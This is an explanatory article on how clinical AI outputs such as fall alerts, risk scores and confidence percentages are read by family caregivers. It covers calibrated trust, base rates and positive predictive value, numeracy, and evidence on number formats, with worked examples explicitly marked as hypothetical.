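# Explaining Clinical AI Outputs to Caregivers So That Trust Matches Reliability

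## Caregivers, clinical AI outputs and calibrated trust

Clinical AI systems turn health data, such as scans, medical records or signals from home sensors, into an estimate, a label or a written account. Clinicians read many of these outputs, but some now go to *lay users*, who are patients, caregivers or members of the public without clinical training. A *caregiver* is a lay person who looks after a patient, usually a relative or friend. Paid care staff are a separate group. Explaining an output to a caregiver should help them rely on it where it is likely to be right and be wary where it is likely to be wrong. Researchers call this *calibrated trust*.

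### Who caregivers are and what they decide

The United States has about 63 million caregivers, according to *New Report Reveals Crisis Point for America's 63 million Family Caregivers* (2025) from AARP, an organisation for older Americans. Over half manage complex medical or nursing tasks such as injections, wound care or medication, but just over 20% have had formal training in such work.

*Prevalence and predictors of artificial intelligence chatbots use for caregiving* (Monin, Angrisani and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey of 1,300 US caregivers, of whom 44% looked after a parent and 20% a spouse or partner. Half lived apart from the person they cared for, which matters for AI outputs because a caregiver who lives elsewhere can't go and check on the person right away.

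Caregivers make some urgent decisions, such as whether to call for help or travel to the patient. All the carers interviewed for *Dementia family carers' needs and wants for technological solutions* worried about falls and other emergencies at home. Many used the phone to check, but frequent calls could leave the person with dementia feeling patronised.

*Machine learning-assisted prognosis prediction and surgical decision-making for glioblastoma* covers a model that predicts the outlook for people with an aggressive brain cancer, to help with decisions about surgery. Of the 14 caregivers in the study, seven feared that a prediction of short survival would leave the patient hopeless, and six worried about how a wrong prediction would affect the patient's wellbeing and treatment plan.

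A clinician can weigh an AI output against other evidence, such as an examination or earlier tests, and has a procedure for what happens next. Ventura, Katzke and colleagues (2026) point out in *Exploring Trust Calibration in XAI* that lay users have to accept, question or disregard the output without those procedures. The paper reports an experiment on AI assessments of skin lesions with 418 UK adults from the general public.

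Caregivers often know the person far better than any clinician does. Li, Chan and colleagues (2026), in *An Open Book, On Whose Terms?*, showed 12 relatives of older adults sample summaries of a stranger's day. One immediately remarked that so much morning activity would be odd for her grandmother, who usually gets going in the early afternoon. The relatives also described feeling a responsibility that they did not expect of professionals. One said, "It's your loved one, right? Not someone you just care for."

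### The outputs that reach caregivers

A *risk score* is a system's estimate of how likely a condition or event is, such as the chance that a mole is a melanoma. A *confidence score* is the system's estimate of how likely its own answer is to be correct, and it usually appears with a label, as in "walking, 70%". The two are easy to confuse on a screen. A confidence score of 30% means that the system's answer is probably wrong, whereas a risk score of 30% may be a very well-founded estimate of the patient's risk. Some displays add another number. In the experiment by Ventura and colleagues, one case had a melanoma score of 98 out of 100 and a "reliability score" of 11. The low reliability score meant that the image looked unlike the ones the model had learned from.

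The system in *Remote activity monitoring for family caregivers of persons living with dementia* generated alerts from motion sensors in the home, at places like the front door, bed, refrigerator and toilet. Software identified the person's normal pattern of activity, then phoned or e-mailed the caregiver when something departed from it. Caregivers could choose what triggered an alert, such as a long stay in the bathroom.

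Lee, Weakley and colleagues (2026) report in *Home Health System Deployment Experience for Geriatric Care Remote Monitoring* that adult children who care from a distance want "intuitive, actionable information" from remote monitoring systems. One dementia carer who was interviewed liked their sensor system but struggled to interpret the data when more than one person was at home. In *Caregiver Responses to Remote Activity Monitor Alerts of Persons with Dementia*, a study of 62 caregivers, Zmora, Finlay and colleagues (2019) note that earlier research had found alerts sometimes reassuring and sometimes highly stressful. In *Adopting and embedding home sensors in social care*, an evaluation in England, staff and families credited sensors with reducing "long lies", the hours a person may spend on the floor after a fall, but some of the same data gave them new worries.

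Written summaries of daily activity are a newer kind of output. Li and colleagues fitted 33 sensors in the apartment of an 81-year-old woman, gave her a smartwatch, and had a language model (the kind of AI behind chatbots) write a summary of each day for her son. He opened the summary on 90% of days over three months. His mother objected to some of the summaries, including one that said she had "remained mostly sedentary". Each sentence in it matched the sensor data, but she felt that it made her look housebound. She would have mentioned things like walking the dog. A summary can evidently mislead even when every statement in it is true, so summaries are harder than labels to judge as right or wrong.

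In the survey by Monin and colleagues, 487 of the 1,300 caregivers had used an AI chatbot, and a quarter of those had used one for caregiving, mostly to find information. People who helped with more tasks and felt less certain in their role were more likely to use one for caregiving, as were people with lower internet literacy. Chatbots normally give no numerical probability with their answers. In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) explain that the model has an internal probability for its answer, but users have to judge the answer's reliability from the wording alone.

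### An invented example: the alert marked "95%"

A woman in her eighties lives alone in a flat with a fall detector. Her daughter lives forty minutes away by car. One afternoon the daughter's phone shows an alert that says only "Fall detected: 95%".

The daughter can ring her mother, ask a neighbour to knock, drive over, call an ambulance, or dismiss the alert as a false alarm. Sending an ambulance when her mother hasn't fallen would waste the crew's time and embarrass her mother, but ignoring a real fall could be far worse. The alert doesn't specify what the 95% is a percentage of, and the chance that her mother is on the floor depends heavily on this.

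### Trust, trustworthiness and reliance

*Trust* is a person's willingness to depend on a system's output. The idea comes from research on automation, where Lee and See defined trust as the attitude that an automated agent will help a person achieve their goals in a situation of uncertainty and vulnerability. *Cognitive transparency and trust calibration in explainable AI systems* repeats this definition. The daughter's situation has both uncertainty and vulnerability. *Trustworthiness* consists of properties of the system, such as competence and reliability. The daughter might have no trust in a highly trustworthy detector because she remembers a string of false alarms from an older model.

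*Reliance* is whether the person follows, checks or ignores the output. It often goes together with trust, but not always. The daughter may think the alert is probably false and drive over anyway, because she could not forgive herself for ignoring a real one. *Over-reliance* means following a wrong output and *under-reliance* means rejecting a right one; older writing on automation calls these "misuse" and "disuse". Ventura and colleagues list another known failure of automation, in which people miss a critical event because the system did not flag it. A daughter who gives up her evening phone call because the detector has sent no alerts runs that risk.

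Sources define trust differently. Health Education England's *Moving from trust to appropriate confidence*, written for healthcare workers, treats trust as yes-or-no and uses "confidence" for a belief that comes in degrees. Its practical point, that a clinician can have good reason to think well of a system and still doubt a particular output, holds whichever word is used. *Adaptive trust calibration for human-AI collaboration* defines trust as the user's own estimate of the probability that the system will succeed. Its framework also includes the user's chance of success without the system. For the daughter, acting without the system means phoning her mother, and if her mother often leaves the phone in another room, she learns little from an unanswered call.

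*Between map and maze*, a review of writing on trust in healthcare AI, objects that the words "overtrust" and "undertrust" imply a universal standard for how much people should trust a system. The objection has some force when applied to reliance, because how readily the daughter should drive over depends on how much a wasted trip matters to her, which no engineer can decide. It has less force against comparing her trust with the share of alerts that turn out to be true, because that comparison needs only a record of what happened, and she still decides what to do about it.

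### A calibrated model and calibrated trust in a model

Engineers also use "calibrated" in a different sense, to describe a model whose stated probabilities match what happens, so that about 80% of the outputs marked 80% are right. *Extrinsic Trust as a Contractual Framework for Accountable AI in Health Care* proposes that health systems ask developers for evidence of this calibration before depending on a model. Developers can produce that evidence from stored cases, without involving users.

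Calibrated trust involves a person, so it can be absent when the model is calibrated or present when the model is not. If a caregiver reads "80%" as "certainly", she trusts the model too much, even if its numbers are accurate. *Learning to Trust* (Li and Steyvers, 2026) reports the reverse in an experiment with 200 people recruited online. One group worked with an AI that overstated its confidence, and most of them learned to discount that confidence over 50 rounds, with feedback after each.

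Even a calibrated model may be little help in finding its mistakes. A model that is right three times out of four and marks every answer "75%" is perfectly calibrated, but nobody can use its confidence to tell which answers are wrong. *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward* (2026) collects measurements of how well language models' confidence separates their right answers from their wrong ones. The usual score is the chance that a randomly picked right answer has higher confidence than a randomly picked wrong one, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. For realistic factual questions, the results cluster between 0.70 and 0.85, which means the confidence levels of right and wrong answers overlap a lot. In one example, cutting the error rate from 25% to 5% by withholding doubtful answers meant also withholding over half of the valid ones.

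### Average gap and discrimination

People's trust has the same two sides, and each needs its own measure. Both measures below put trust on a scale from 0 to 1.

- **Average gap** = mean trust − share of outputs that were correct. A positive value means too much trust overall, a negative value too little.
- **Discrimination** = mean trust in correct outputs − mean trust in incorrect outputs. Zero means that the person trusts wrong outputs just as much as right ones.

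Suppose a caregiver receives 12 outputs, 10 of them right, and trusts each one at 0.83. The share correct is 10/12, or about 0.833, so the average gap between her trust and the system's accuracy is almost zero. Her average trust is the same for right and wrong outputs, so discrimination is 0.83 − 0.83 = 0. Her overall opinion of the system is accurate, but she can't use it to identify the two wrong outputs. The table compares her (caregiver A) with two other hypothetical caregivers who receive the same 12 outputs.

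| Caregiver | Trust in each of the 10 right outputs | Trust in each of the 2 wrong outputs | Mean trust | Average gap | Discrimination |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.83 | 0.83 | 0.83 | about 0 | 0 |
| B | 0.90 | 0.30 | 0.80 | −0.03 | 0.60 |
| C | 0.60 | 0.20 | 0.53 | −0.30 | 0.40 |

If each of them acts whenever her trust is above 0.5, A follows all 12 outputs and over-relies twice. B and C make no mistakes, even though C's average gap is by far the worst of the three. If they act only above 0.7, C rejects everything, including ten outputs that were right, while B still makes no mistakes. So whether a poor average gap does harm depends on how much certainty a person wants before acting, but no threshold can help someone with zero discrimination.

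Statisticians test medical prediction models with measures similar to both of these. The average gap resembles "calibration-in-the-large", which *Meta-analysis of prediction model performance across multiple studies* defines as the difference between the mean predicted and mean observed numbers of outcomes. Discrimination has the same form as the "Yates slope" in *Effects of Different Missing Data Imputation Techniques*, a study of diabetes prediction. The Yates slope is the mean predicted probability among people who had the disease minus the mean among those who did not.

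Both measures have limits. Too much trust in some outputs can cancel out too little in others and leave an average gap of zero, so Steyvers and colleagues group answers by confidence and measure the error within each group. Measuring discrimination requires at least one wrong output. If every alert the daughter has received was true, her record cannot show whether she would spot a false one.

### What is known about caregivers' own trust

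Chen, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Self-reported understanding and attitudes of healthcare workers and caregivers toward artificial intelligence*, compared 159 caregivers with 102 doctors and nurses at a children's hospital in Fujian, China. On a scale from 1 to 4, caregivers rated their trust in AI involvement in medical decisions at 2.81 on average, and staff rated theirs at 2.49. Caregivers were also less likely to worry about inaccuracy and misdiagnosis (57% versus 80%). People who rated their own understanding of AI higher did not report noticeably less trust once the analysis adjusted for group, age, sex and education, so caregivers' limited knowledge of AI may not explain the difference in trust.

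The survey covered one hospital, with a questionnaire the researchers wrote themselves, and "AI" mainly meant general chatbots such as ChatGPT and DeepSeek, so the result may not apply to clinical systems. The caregivers trusted AI more than the staff did, but the survey did not compare anyone's trust with how often the AI was right, so it does not show that the caregivers trusted AI too much.

There is little direct evidence on caregivers. *A Systematic Review of User-Centred Evaluation of Explainable AI in Healthcare* (Donoso-Guzmán, Sirka Kacafírková and colleagues, 2025) covers 82 user studies. Its list of eligible users includes professionals, patients and people without a health condition, but not caregivers. In dementia care, caregivers' views on AI are scattered across interview studies, according to *Family and informal caregivers' acceptance, concerns and expectations*, a plan for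 a review that would bring them together.

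## Why a number without an explanation confuses

The percentage in the daughter's alert, "Fall detected: 95%", could be any of four quantities.

| Quantity | What "95%" would mean in the alert |
|---|---|
| Risk score | Her mother has a 95% chance of falling within some period |
| Confidence score | The system puts the chance that this alert is right at 95% |
| Reliability score, as in the skin-lesion experiment | This afternoon's sensor readings closely resemble the detector's training data |
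| Overall accuracy | The detector gave the right answer in 95% of test cases |

The daughter wants to know whether her mother is on the floor now. She could learn that from a calibrated confidence score, but not from the other three numbers. One of these numbers can also be high while another is low, as with the skin lesion that scored 98 for melanoma and 11 for reliability.

Even a percentage labeled "confidence" may not be a measured success rate. *Beyond Predictions* (2025) describes where such scores come from. Some models calculate a probability for each possible answer. Others combine many small models and report the share that voted for the answer, so "95%" may mean that 95 out of 100 decision trees voted "fall". Someone has to check alerts with that score against real falls to find out whether 95% of them are correct. Language models can also rate their own confidence on request,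 sometimes very badly. In *VIALS* (2026), a test using images from the life sciences, models rated their confidence from 1 to 5, and the answers they rated 4 or 5 were right at most 30% of the time.

Lay users interpret an unexplained number in different ways. Warren, Eser and colleagues (2026), in *When Should I Trust This?*, interviewed eight American chatbot users aged 16 to 29 and showed them a chatbot's replies about a medicine's side effects, with confidence marked in several ways, including "85%" and "30%". Some interviewees took the percentage as the chance that the reply was correct. Others took it as the proportion of the reply that was accurate, or the proportion that came from the cited source. One believed that high confidence meant the system had already double-checked, so she wouldn't need to. Several switched between interpretations during their interview.

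Most of the eight still preferred percentages to "high" and "low" because numbers seemed more exact, although some found them vague without an explanation of how the system had calculated them. These responses don't show how common each misreading is, but all eight used AI at least weekly, so unfamiliarity with chatbots is not an obvious explanation. People disagree about what confidence information means, but they evidently want it. Warren and colleagues also surveyed 1,000 American adults who used AI at least monthly, and 79% said that for health advice it was important to know when a chatbot was not confident.

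### Why most alarms can be false

The 95% may be the detector's *sensitivity* in the maker's tests, which is the share of real falls that set off an alarm. The daughter already has an alarm on her phone, so she needs to know the *positive predictive value*, the share of alarms that are real falls. This depends on how often her mother falls as well as on the quality of the detector.

Suppose that 10 out of 1,000 days have one fall each. The detector has 95% sensitivity and raises a false alarm on 5% of the days without a fall.

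- Real alarms: 95% of 10 = 9.5
- False alarms: 5% of 990 = 49.5
- All alarms: 9.5 + 49.5 = 59
- Positive predictive value: 9.5 ÷ 59 = about 16%

Roughly five alarms in six are false. The detector catches nearly every fall, but days without a fall are so much more common that false alarms on 5% of them outnumber the real alarms. If *p* is the share of days with a fall, *s* the sensitivity and *f* the false-alarm rate, the positive predictive value, or the share of alarms that are real, is *sp* ÷ (*sp* + *f*(1 − *p*)).

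Now give the same detector to someone who falls ten times as often.

| | 10 falls in 1,000 days | 100 falls in 1,000 days |
|---|---|---|
| Real alarms | 9.5 | 95 |
| False alarms | 49.5 | 45 |
| All alarms | 59 | 140 |
| Positive predictive value | 16% | 68% |
| Falls missed | 0.5 | 5 |

An alarm is now probably real, even though the device has not changed. The same reasoning applies to one person over time. The daughter may know that her mother started taking a new tablet on Monday and has felt dizzy since, while the detector may have no data on either. In that case, a fall is more likely this week than usual, so an alarm is more likely to be real.

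In both columns the detector is right on 950 of the 1,000 days, so its maker could truthfully advertise 95% accuracy as well as 95% sensitivity. In the first column, a detector with a flat battery would miss all 10 falls but still be 99% accurate, because it would be right on the other 990 days.

If the 95% is instead a calibrated confidence score for this user, it already accounts for how rare falls are, and the chance that her mother has fallen is 95%. The same alert can therefore mean a 95% or a 16% chance of a fall, depending on which quantity the designers chose to show.

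People who see only the detector's hit rate are likely to overestimate the chance of a real fall. They judge from the quality of the evidence and neglect how common falls are, which psychologists call the *base-rate fallacy*. *Beyond Predictions* cites it as one of the errors people often make with probabilities.

A similar concern has come up with smartwatches that look for irregular heart rhythms. *An Explainable AI Application (AF'fective) to Support Monitoring of Patients* (She, Siriaraya and colleagues, 2025) notes that such models have reached 97% accuracy, but that researchers have warned against using them to screen whole populations because of possible false positives. The fall-detector arithmetic suggests why high accuracy doesn't remove this concern, since most people in a general population don't have the condition.

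Adding more performance figures to the screen does not by itself prevent confusion. *Interactive Machine Learning Interfaces for Disease Risk Prediction* (Ngai, Bradbury and Homm, 2026) describes a diabetes risk display that included the model's accuracy, precision (positive predictive value) and recall (sensitivity). A lay user has to distinguish these three percentages about the model from the percentage about the patient. The 15 people who tried the display, who were recruited through personal connections and had an average age of 28, often understood it better than they had thought. Unclear terms, ambiguous wording about risk and unexplained inputs still made it harder for them to understand.

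### No threshold for action

Suppose the daughter learns that an alarm like this one has a 16% chance of being real. She still has to decide whether to get in the car, and 16% sounds low.

Whether a 16% chance of a fall justifies the trip depends on how much harm each possible mistake would do. If *C* is the harm of a wasted trip and *L* is the harm of ignoring a real fall, going makes sense when the chance of a fall is above *C* ÷ (*C* + *L*). If she thinks ignoring a real fall would be 20 times as bad as a wasted trip, the threshold is 1/21, or just under 5%, and 16% is well above it. A neighbour with a key could check with less trouble, which would lower the threshold further. But the detector sends her about 50 false alarms in 1,000 days, and driving forty minutes each way for every one would take more than 66 hours. She might reasonably decide to ring first.

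The same gap exists in hospital medicine, where clinicians know thresholds that lay users have no reason to know. Clinicians diagnosing ovarian tumours often use a threshold of 10% estimated cancer risk, above which a model's output may count in favour of surgery. A husband who reads "cancer risk: 12%" on his wife's results could easily take it as good news.

Replacing the number with a word does not supply the threshold. *Nurse-led digital triage and health literacy navigation*, which argues for giving nurses a role in interpreting AI triage, notes that a "moderate risk" label means little without clinical training. It argues that even "seek urgent care within 24 hours", which does contain an instruction, often creates uncertainty because the patient doesn't know why the system recommended it or what could happen if they did nothing.

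### Chance of what, by when, compared with whom

A risk score also needs an event, a time span and something to compare it with. A caregiver might read "Stroke risk: 12%" in her father's online record. If the 12% covers ten years and the risk is spread evenly, his chance of a stroke in the coming year is about 1.3%. If it covers the next month, his situation is far more urgent. If the average for men of his age is 11%, she learns little about him in particular from the score, but if the average is 3%, something about his health has quadrupled his risk.

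Research suggests that many people struggle to understand heart-risk scores, even though these normally give the chance of a specific event, a heart attack or stroke, within five or ten years. In *Implementation of cardiovascular disease risk prediction scores in Sub-Saharan Africa*, Gouws, Araya and colleagues (2026) reviewed 41 publications from 34 studies or programmes in ten countries. They found that people often couldn't interpret percentages and time spans without substantial support, and preferred an interactive explanation with categories, such as colours for low, moderate and high risk. In Seychelles, only half of patients could give any estimate of their own risk, and those who did often underestimated it.

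In one of the studies in the review, participants from a low-income community in South Africa knew about individual risk factors for heart disease, but they thought of risk itself as something a person either has or doesn't have. Gouws and colleagues report that this made graded probabilities largely ineffective. The difference between 12% and 25% may mean nothing to someone who thinks this way, and a better-calibrated model would not help.

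This yes-or-no reading comes from a single interview-based study, and the review did not assess the quality of its sources. The people studied were mostly patients and community members, and most of the scores were conventional charts and calculators. Still, an AI system that outputs a ten-year percentage would give these readers the same kind of number.

### A group figure read as a verdict on one person

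When a model gives a patient a risk of 20%, it means that about 20% of people with the same values on the model's inputs will have the event. The patient will either have it or not. Barreñada, Steyerberg and colleagues (2025) argue in *The fundamental problem of risk prediction for individuals* that a true individual risk does not exist. Everyone belongs to many groups. The woman with the fall detector is over 80, lives alone and walks a dog, and each of these groups has its own rate of falls. Changing which inputs the model uses changes the group she is compared with, and her predicted risk changes with it.

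They measured how much this and other modelling choices matter in diagnosing ovarian cancer. They varied the type of model, the method of measuring tumours, the method of handling missing data, and the hospital that supplied the training data, which gave 594 versions. They trained each version on 100 random samples of patients, producing 59,400 models, and used every model to estimate the risk for the same 100 real patients.

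The models did well across the group, giving a patient with cancer a higher risk than a patient without it more than 90% of the time on average. But their estimates for individual patients varied widely. Even with 10,000 (synthetic) patients in each training sample, the middle 95% of estimates for a patient spanned 39 percentage points on average, and 99 points in one case. With the 10% threshold for surgery, about 11% of models, on average, would have led to a different decision from the majority. Larger training samples barely reduced this disagreement.

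A model can improve decisions across many patients even when its estimate for any one of them is very uncertain, so Barreñada and colleagues do not conclude that such models are useless. But their result does mean that the displayed figure looks more precise than it is. A relative who sees "23%" has no way to know that an equally good model might have produced 8% or 45%. Calibration testing does not reveal this either, because it compares estimates with outcomes across groups.

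Ji and Wang (2026) suggest in *AI-driven high-risk pregnancy prediction* that people may also defer to a score because it looks exact or because the health system seems to endorse it. They argue that pregnant women and their families may hear a probability as an inevitability, especially when nobody has told them the usual risk or explained the uncertainty. They call the possible result "predictive anxiety", in which a person experiences a probability as a verdict. In one of their hypothetical cases, a system raises a woman's risk rating for pre-eclampsia, a dangerous condition involving high blood pressure, from "moderate" to "high" at 22 weeks. Her doctors respond with weekly visits and an extra scan, which she takes as confirmation that her body is failing.

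The paper is an argument and contains no new data. Ji and Wang acknowledge that there is almost no direct research on how AI risk scores affect mental health in pregnancy. Their best support is that false positives in prenatal screening raise anxiety in the short term. That makes the mechanism plausible, but a screening result that calls for a follow-up test differs from a score that the software keeps updating for months. The paper also includes little about how the pregnant woman's relatives react.

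### Patients and relatives discuss a stroke prediction

In *The Significance of a Cerebrovascular Accident Outcome Prediction Model*, Allaart, van Houwelingen and colleagues (2025) showed an AI output to caregivers as well as patients. Their model predicts how well a person will function three months after a stroke and how long they will stay in a rehabilitation centre. The researchers made a mock-up that gave results for two fictional patients, each in two versions, one in plain text and one with charts. The mock-up also showed which factors had influenced the prediction. They then held six focus groups at a Dutch hospital, three with a total of nine stroke patients and four caregivers, and three with a total of eight health professionals.

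One patient disliked percentages because, he said, nobody can say what a figure like 90% measures. His complaint applies to almost every gap described so far. A 90% chance of a good recovery could describe the model's confidence or the patient's prospects, and "good" might mean walking or only living at home. The figure also can't tell him whether he will be among the 90% who recover well.

Several patients and caregivers struggled to understand the display even after a second explanation, partly because of the medical terms. Most could follow it if they looked for longer, but they agreed that they needed a clinician's explanation or a simple written one. The professionals had noticed that in ordinary conversations patients always say they understand, even when they don't. A hospital that only asked families whether a score was clear might therefore get a misleading answer.

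Some caregivers objected that the prediction was too absolute. A neurologist had been unable to predict recovery for one participant's family, who wondered about the model, "Won't we get the wrong expectations from an overview like this?" One caregiver wanted a disclaimer because the outcome could never be 100% right. Others said a prediction would be convenient in the pre-discharge conversation and could add to what the staff told them. Most patients and caregivers also did not want professionals to hold back bad results. Families could find the number difficult and still want it, especially if they had felt unprepared for rehabilitation.

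Four caregivers are too few to show how common any of these views is. The researchers separated patients from professionals so that both could speak freely, but they put caregivers in the same groups as patients. A wife might have been more candid about a bleak prediction if her husband had not been in the room. The discussions also took place months after the strokes and were about fictional people, so reactions to a real prediction at the bedside could be quite different.

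### Numeracy and distress

*Numeracy* is the ability to understand and use numbers, including probabilities and percentages. *Numeracy and Interpretation of Prognostic Estimates in Intracerebral Hemorrhage* (Leiter, Motta and colleagues, 2018) found that it is not the same as general education in a study of 96 people making decisions for patients in an American neurological intensive care unit. Participants read descriptions of five hypothetical patients with a brain haemorrhage, each with a numerical chance of survival and of functional independence based on established clinical scores, and then made their own estimates.

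Although the group was relatively well educated, 42 of the 96 participants had poor numeracy. More than half of the estimates (55%) disagreed with the number on the page. The odds of agreement were about 24 times as high for people with high numeracy, even after adjusting for education and religion. The size of this effect is very uncertain, with a plausible range of about 6 to 98 times. Numeracy also affected which goals of care participants chose, so a misread number could change a patient's treatment.

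However, relatives can understand a number and still disagree with it. A daughter may understand that the doctor gives her father a 20% chance of survival and still think he will live. Oppenheim, Lee and colleagues (2020), in *Effect of Intensivist Communication in a Simulated Setting on Interpretation of Prognosis*, separated disagreement from misunderstanding in a randomised trial with 302 relatives of people with severe lung disease. The relatives imagined that their family member was in intensive care and watched one of four videos in which a doctor answered the question "What do you think is most likely to happen?" In all four, the doctor expected the patient to die. The relatives then estimated the chance of survival twice, once as they thought the doctor saw it and once as they saw it themselves.

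In one of the trial's videos, the doctor said directly that the patient would most likely not survive. In another, he said that many people like the relative's father do not survive this type of illness. Relatives who heard the second answer thought the doctor's estimate of survival was higher, by 10 percentage points on average, than those who heard the first. The group statement seems to have made it easier for relatives to think that their own case was different, whereas Ji and Wang worry that people will take a statement about a group as a verdict on one person. A display that reports what happened to "patients like yours" could have the same effect as the doctor's group statement, although the trial used spoken words without numbers.

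Whichever video they saw, 70% to 79% of relatives were more hopeful than they believed the doctor to be, and the size of this gap hardly varied between the videos. Hearing the direct answer lowered relatives' own estimates of the chance of survival by 19 percentage points, compared with hearing the doctor turn the conversation to the patient's wishes. But it lowered their guesses at the doctor's estimate by the same amount, so the gap remained. A better explanation of an AI prediction might likewise make a caregiver less hopeful but still leave her expecting her relative to do better than predicted.

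In *Comparison of the accuracy of residents, senior physicians and surrogate decision-makers*, a study at one hospital, relatives were usually too optimistic when they predicted whether critically ill patients would survive. Their accuracy also depended on whether the researchers asked about the chance of death or the chance of survival, even though the two add up to 100%.

The effect of distress is harder to determine. Oppenheim and colleagues recruited relatives who were at home and not in crisis, because anxiety, depression and lack of sleep are common among families in intensive care and probably affect how they take in a prognosis. Most of these calmer relatives were still more hopeful than they thought the doctor was, so acute distress can't fully explain families' optimism. The trial had no distressed group for comparison, so it could not measure the effect of distress.

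Confusing information can also cause distress. *Shared Decision-Making for Patients with Stroke in Neurocritical Care*, a review of interview studies, describes one study of 52 people making decisions for patients with a brain haemorrhage. Conflicting prognoses left them upset or frustrated, and staff confused them by using different terms for the same diagnosis. An AI prediction that differs from the doctor's would be one more conflicting prognosis. The review *Advanced cancer patients' understanding of prognostic information* reports that caregivers of cancer patients often report at least as much distress as the patients do, but it leaves the effect of that distress on their understanding to future research.

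## The case for keeping the number and presenting it better

Researchers in risk communication, who study how people understand the chances of medical events, think the main problem with "Fall detected: 95%" is its format. If the designers removed the number, the daughter would see only "Fall detected" and have no idea how often the detector is wrong.

A number also lets people with different stakes reach different decisions. The daughter and a neighbour with a key can each compare the same 16% with their own threshold for acting. If the designers replace the number with "likely" or "check now", they decide for both people how bad a wasted trip is.

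Words are also vaguer than they seem. The review *Imprecision and Preferences in Interpretation of Verbal Probabilities in Health* found that the average percentage people gave for "rare" ranged from 7% to 21% across studies, and for "common" from 34% to 71%. In 10 of 12 samples, most people preferred numbers, either alone or with words.

A small change in wording can make a number much clearer. *Presenting quantitative information about decision outcomes*, a guide for writers of patient decision aids (materials that help patients choose between options), compares two sentences. The first, "The chance of developing diabetes is 10%", leaves out who is at risk and over what period. The second, "Every year 10% of those with pre-diabetes will develop diabetes", keeps the number and adds both facts.

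### The formats and the evidence for them

The largest recent body of evidence is the Making Numbers Meaningful review, which covers 1,119 findings from 316 papers published up to 2020. In *Evidence on Methods for Communicating Health-Related Probabilities*, Zikmund-Fisher, Benda and Ancker (2025) used the review to check 35 recommendations from international guidance on decision aids. It strongly supported some, such as using charts that show the whole group, and gave weaker support to others, such as labelling a number "high" or "low". Nothing in the review contradicted the guidance. However, the check was not fully independent, because Zikmund-Fisher also co-wrote part of that guidance, *Current Best Practice for Presenting Probabilities in Patient Decision Aids*, with Bonner, Trevena and colleagues.

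The review included patients and other lay readers, not caregivers in particular. It was about the chances of health events, so it applies more to risk scores than to confidence scores.

*Natural frequencies* are whole-number counts reported with the size of the full group. In the fall-detector example, about 10 of the 59 alarms in 1,000 days are real. To get the same answer from percentages, a reader has to combine the sensitivity, the false-alarm rate and the share of days with a fall. The counts make this easier because they make the relation between part and whole transparent, as *Explaining success in Bayesian reasoning with the adaptive toolbox and expertise* puts it.

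People still find these problems hard, even with natural frequencies. *The effectiveness and acceptability of evidence synthesis summary formats* cites a 2017 meta-analysis in which 24% of people got the right answer with natural frequencies, compared with 4% with probabilities. In *Risk expression using likelihood ratios and natural frequencies in Bayesian inference tasks*, a trial with medical and psychology students, 36% correctly worked out the chance that a positive test was right when they had natural frequencies, compared with 22% when they had the more technical odds and likelihood ratios. Most students got this wrong even in the better format, so a caregiver shouldn't have to attempt it during an emergency. The software can do the calculation and display the result.

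For that single result, "16 in 100" and "16%" seem interchangeable. *How Point (Single-Probability) Tasks Are Affected by Probability Format, Part 2* (Ancker, Benda and colleagues, 2025) found strong evidence that people perceive a chance as equally large in either form. But they perceive it as larger when it is written as "1 in 6". *How to Make Sense of the Making Numbers Meaningful Systematic Review* (Zikmund-Fisher and Ancker, 2025) adds that "1 in X" figures are hard to compare. For example, "1 in 20" is a smaller chance than "1 in 6", even though 20 is the bigger number.

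An *absolute risk* is the chance itself, such as 12%, whereas a *relative risk* is a ratio, such as "four times the average". Four times 3% is 12%, but four times 0.1% is only 0.4%, so a relative risk can make a tiny danger sound large. Designers can instead show the absolute risk beside the average for similar people. This might help patients like those in *Beyond Fracture Probability*, who often mistake a high fracture risk (20% or more) for a low or intermediate one. But of 15 findings on adding an average, seven showed an effect on how likely or worrying the risk seemed, and about as many showed none.

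An *icon array* is a grid of small figures, often 100, with some coloured in. With 16 coloured figures among 84 plain ones, a reader can see the real falls and the false alarms together. Ancker and colleagues found strong evidence that a chance looks larger if the designer leaves out the plain figures. They also found that a chance looks smaller to people when shown as a full array than as a number. These results don't establish which impression is more accurate.

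A bar chart shows a probability as a length, and a *doughnut chart* shows it as part of a ring, with room for the percentage in the middle. In *How Point (Single-Probability) Tasks Are Affected by Probability Format, Part 1*, Ancker, Benda and colleagues (2025) found that people calculated better with bar charts that included numbers than with numbers or charts alone. This was one of the few firm results in this part of the review. Most of the evidence on whether format helps people remember or understand a single probability was weak or insufficient.

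A label beside the number, as in "12% (high)", is meant to supply some of the missing context. There is weak evidence that such labels help people distinguish levels of risk and that they amplify people's reactions. A label can also be wrong for a particular reader, since 12% may be high for a surgeon but too low to matter to someone deciding about a minor precaution.

When equally good models disagree about a risk, as they did for ovarian tumours, a range such as "10% to 50%" would show the uncertainty more openly than a single number. The effects of using a range are unclear, because 12 findings on whether uncertainty makes a chance seem larger conflict. In one study, a wide range made the information seem less credible, but a narrow one did not. Lower trust is appropriate if the estimate really is that uncertain.

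### Six caregivers and a reliability percentage

The closest evidence on the daughter's kind of alert is from the University of Twente in the Netherlands. For *Low-Fidelity Prototype of a Sensor-Dependent Interaction Platform*, Sharma, Grotenhuijs and colleagues (2024) interviewed six people aged 53 to 61 who cared for a parent. The parents were between 79 and 91, had cognitive impairment and lived alone. One caregiver lived next door and another lived two hours away.

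The planned system, which was still at an early stage, would use Wi-Fi signals to detect falls, agitation and everyday activities. The caregivers watched a short video about it, then thought aloud as they worked through a clickable mock-up. The simulated fall included a phone call to the caregiver and a reminder if nobody answered within five minutes. Another screen showed the time and place of the fall, the parent's current state and the system's confidence in its prediction. Sharma and colleagues also call this figure a reliability percentage, but it is a confidence score, unlike the reliability score in the skin-lesion experiment.

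Four of the six caregivers liked having the percentage. One found it a useful reminder that the system could make mistakes, for instance if her mother had dropped something and was trying to pick it up. Another felt that at 80% she "should really take this seriously". At a low percentage they might relax slightly, but they still wanted to make sure their parent was safe.

One woman said it made no difference to her whether an alert was marked 50% or 80%. She thought the number would matter to care staff, who might receive six alerts at once and could go to the one marked 80% before the one marked 30%. Her indifference was reasonable if she would act on either figure. The number becomes useful when some alerts fall below her threshold for acting, or when she has to choose between several.

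Another caregiver couldn't judge what 10%, 20% or 80% meant, and suggested words such as "very reliable" and "less reliable". Sharma and colleagues did not test whether the other five understood the percentage any better, for example by asking how many alerts marked 80% would be false. All six already used a digital care platform and had taken part in a similar study, so they may have been more comfortable than most caregivers with a percentage on a screen.

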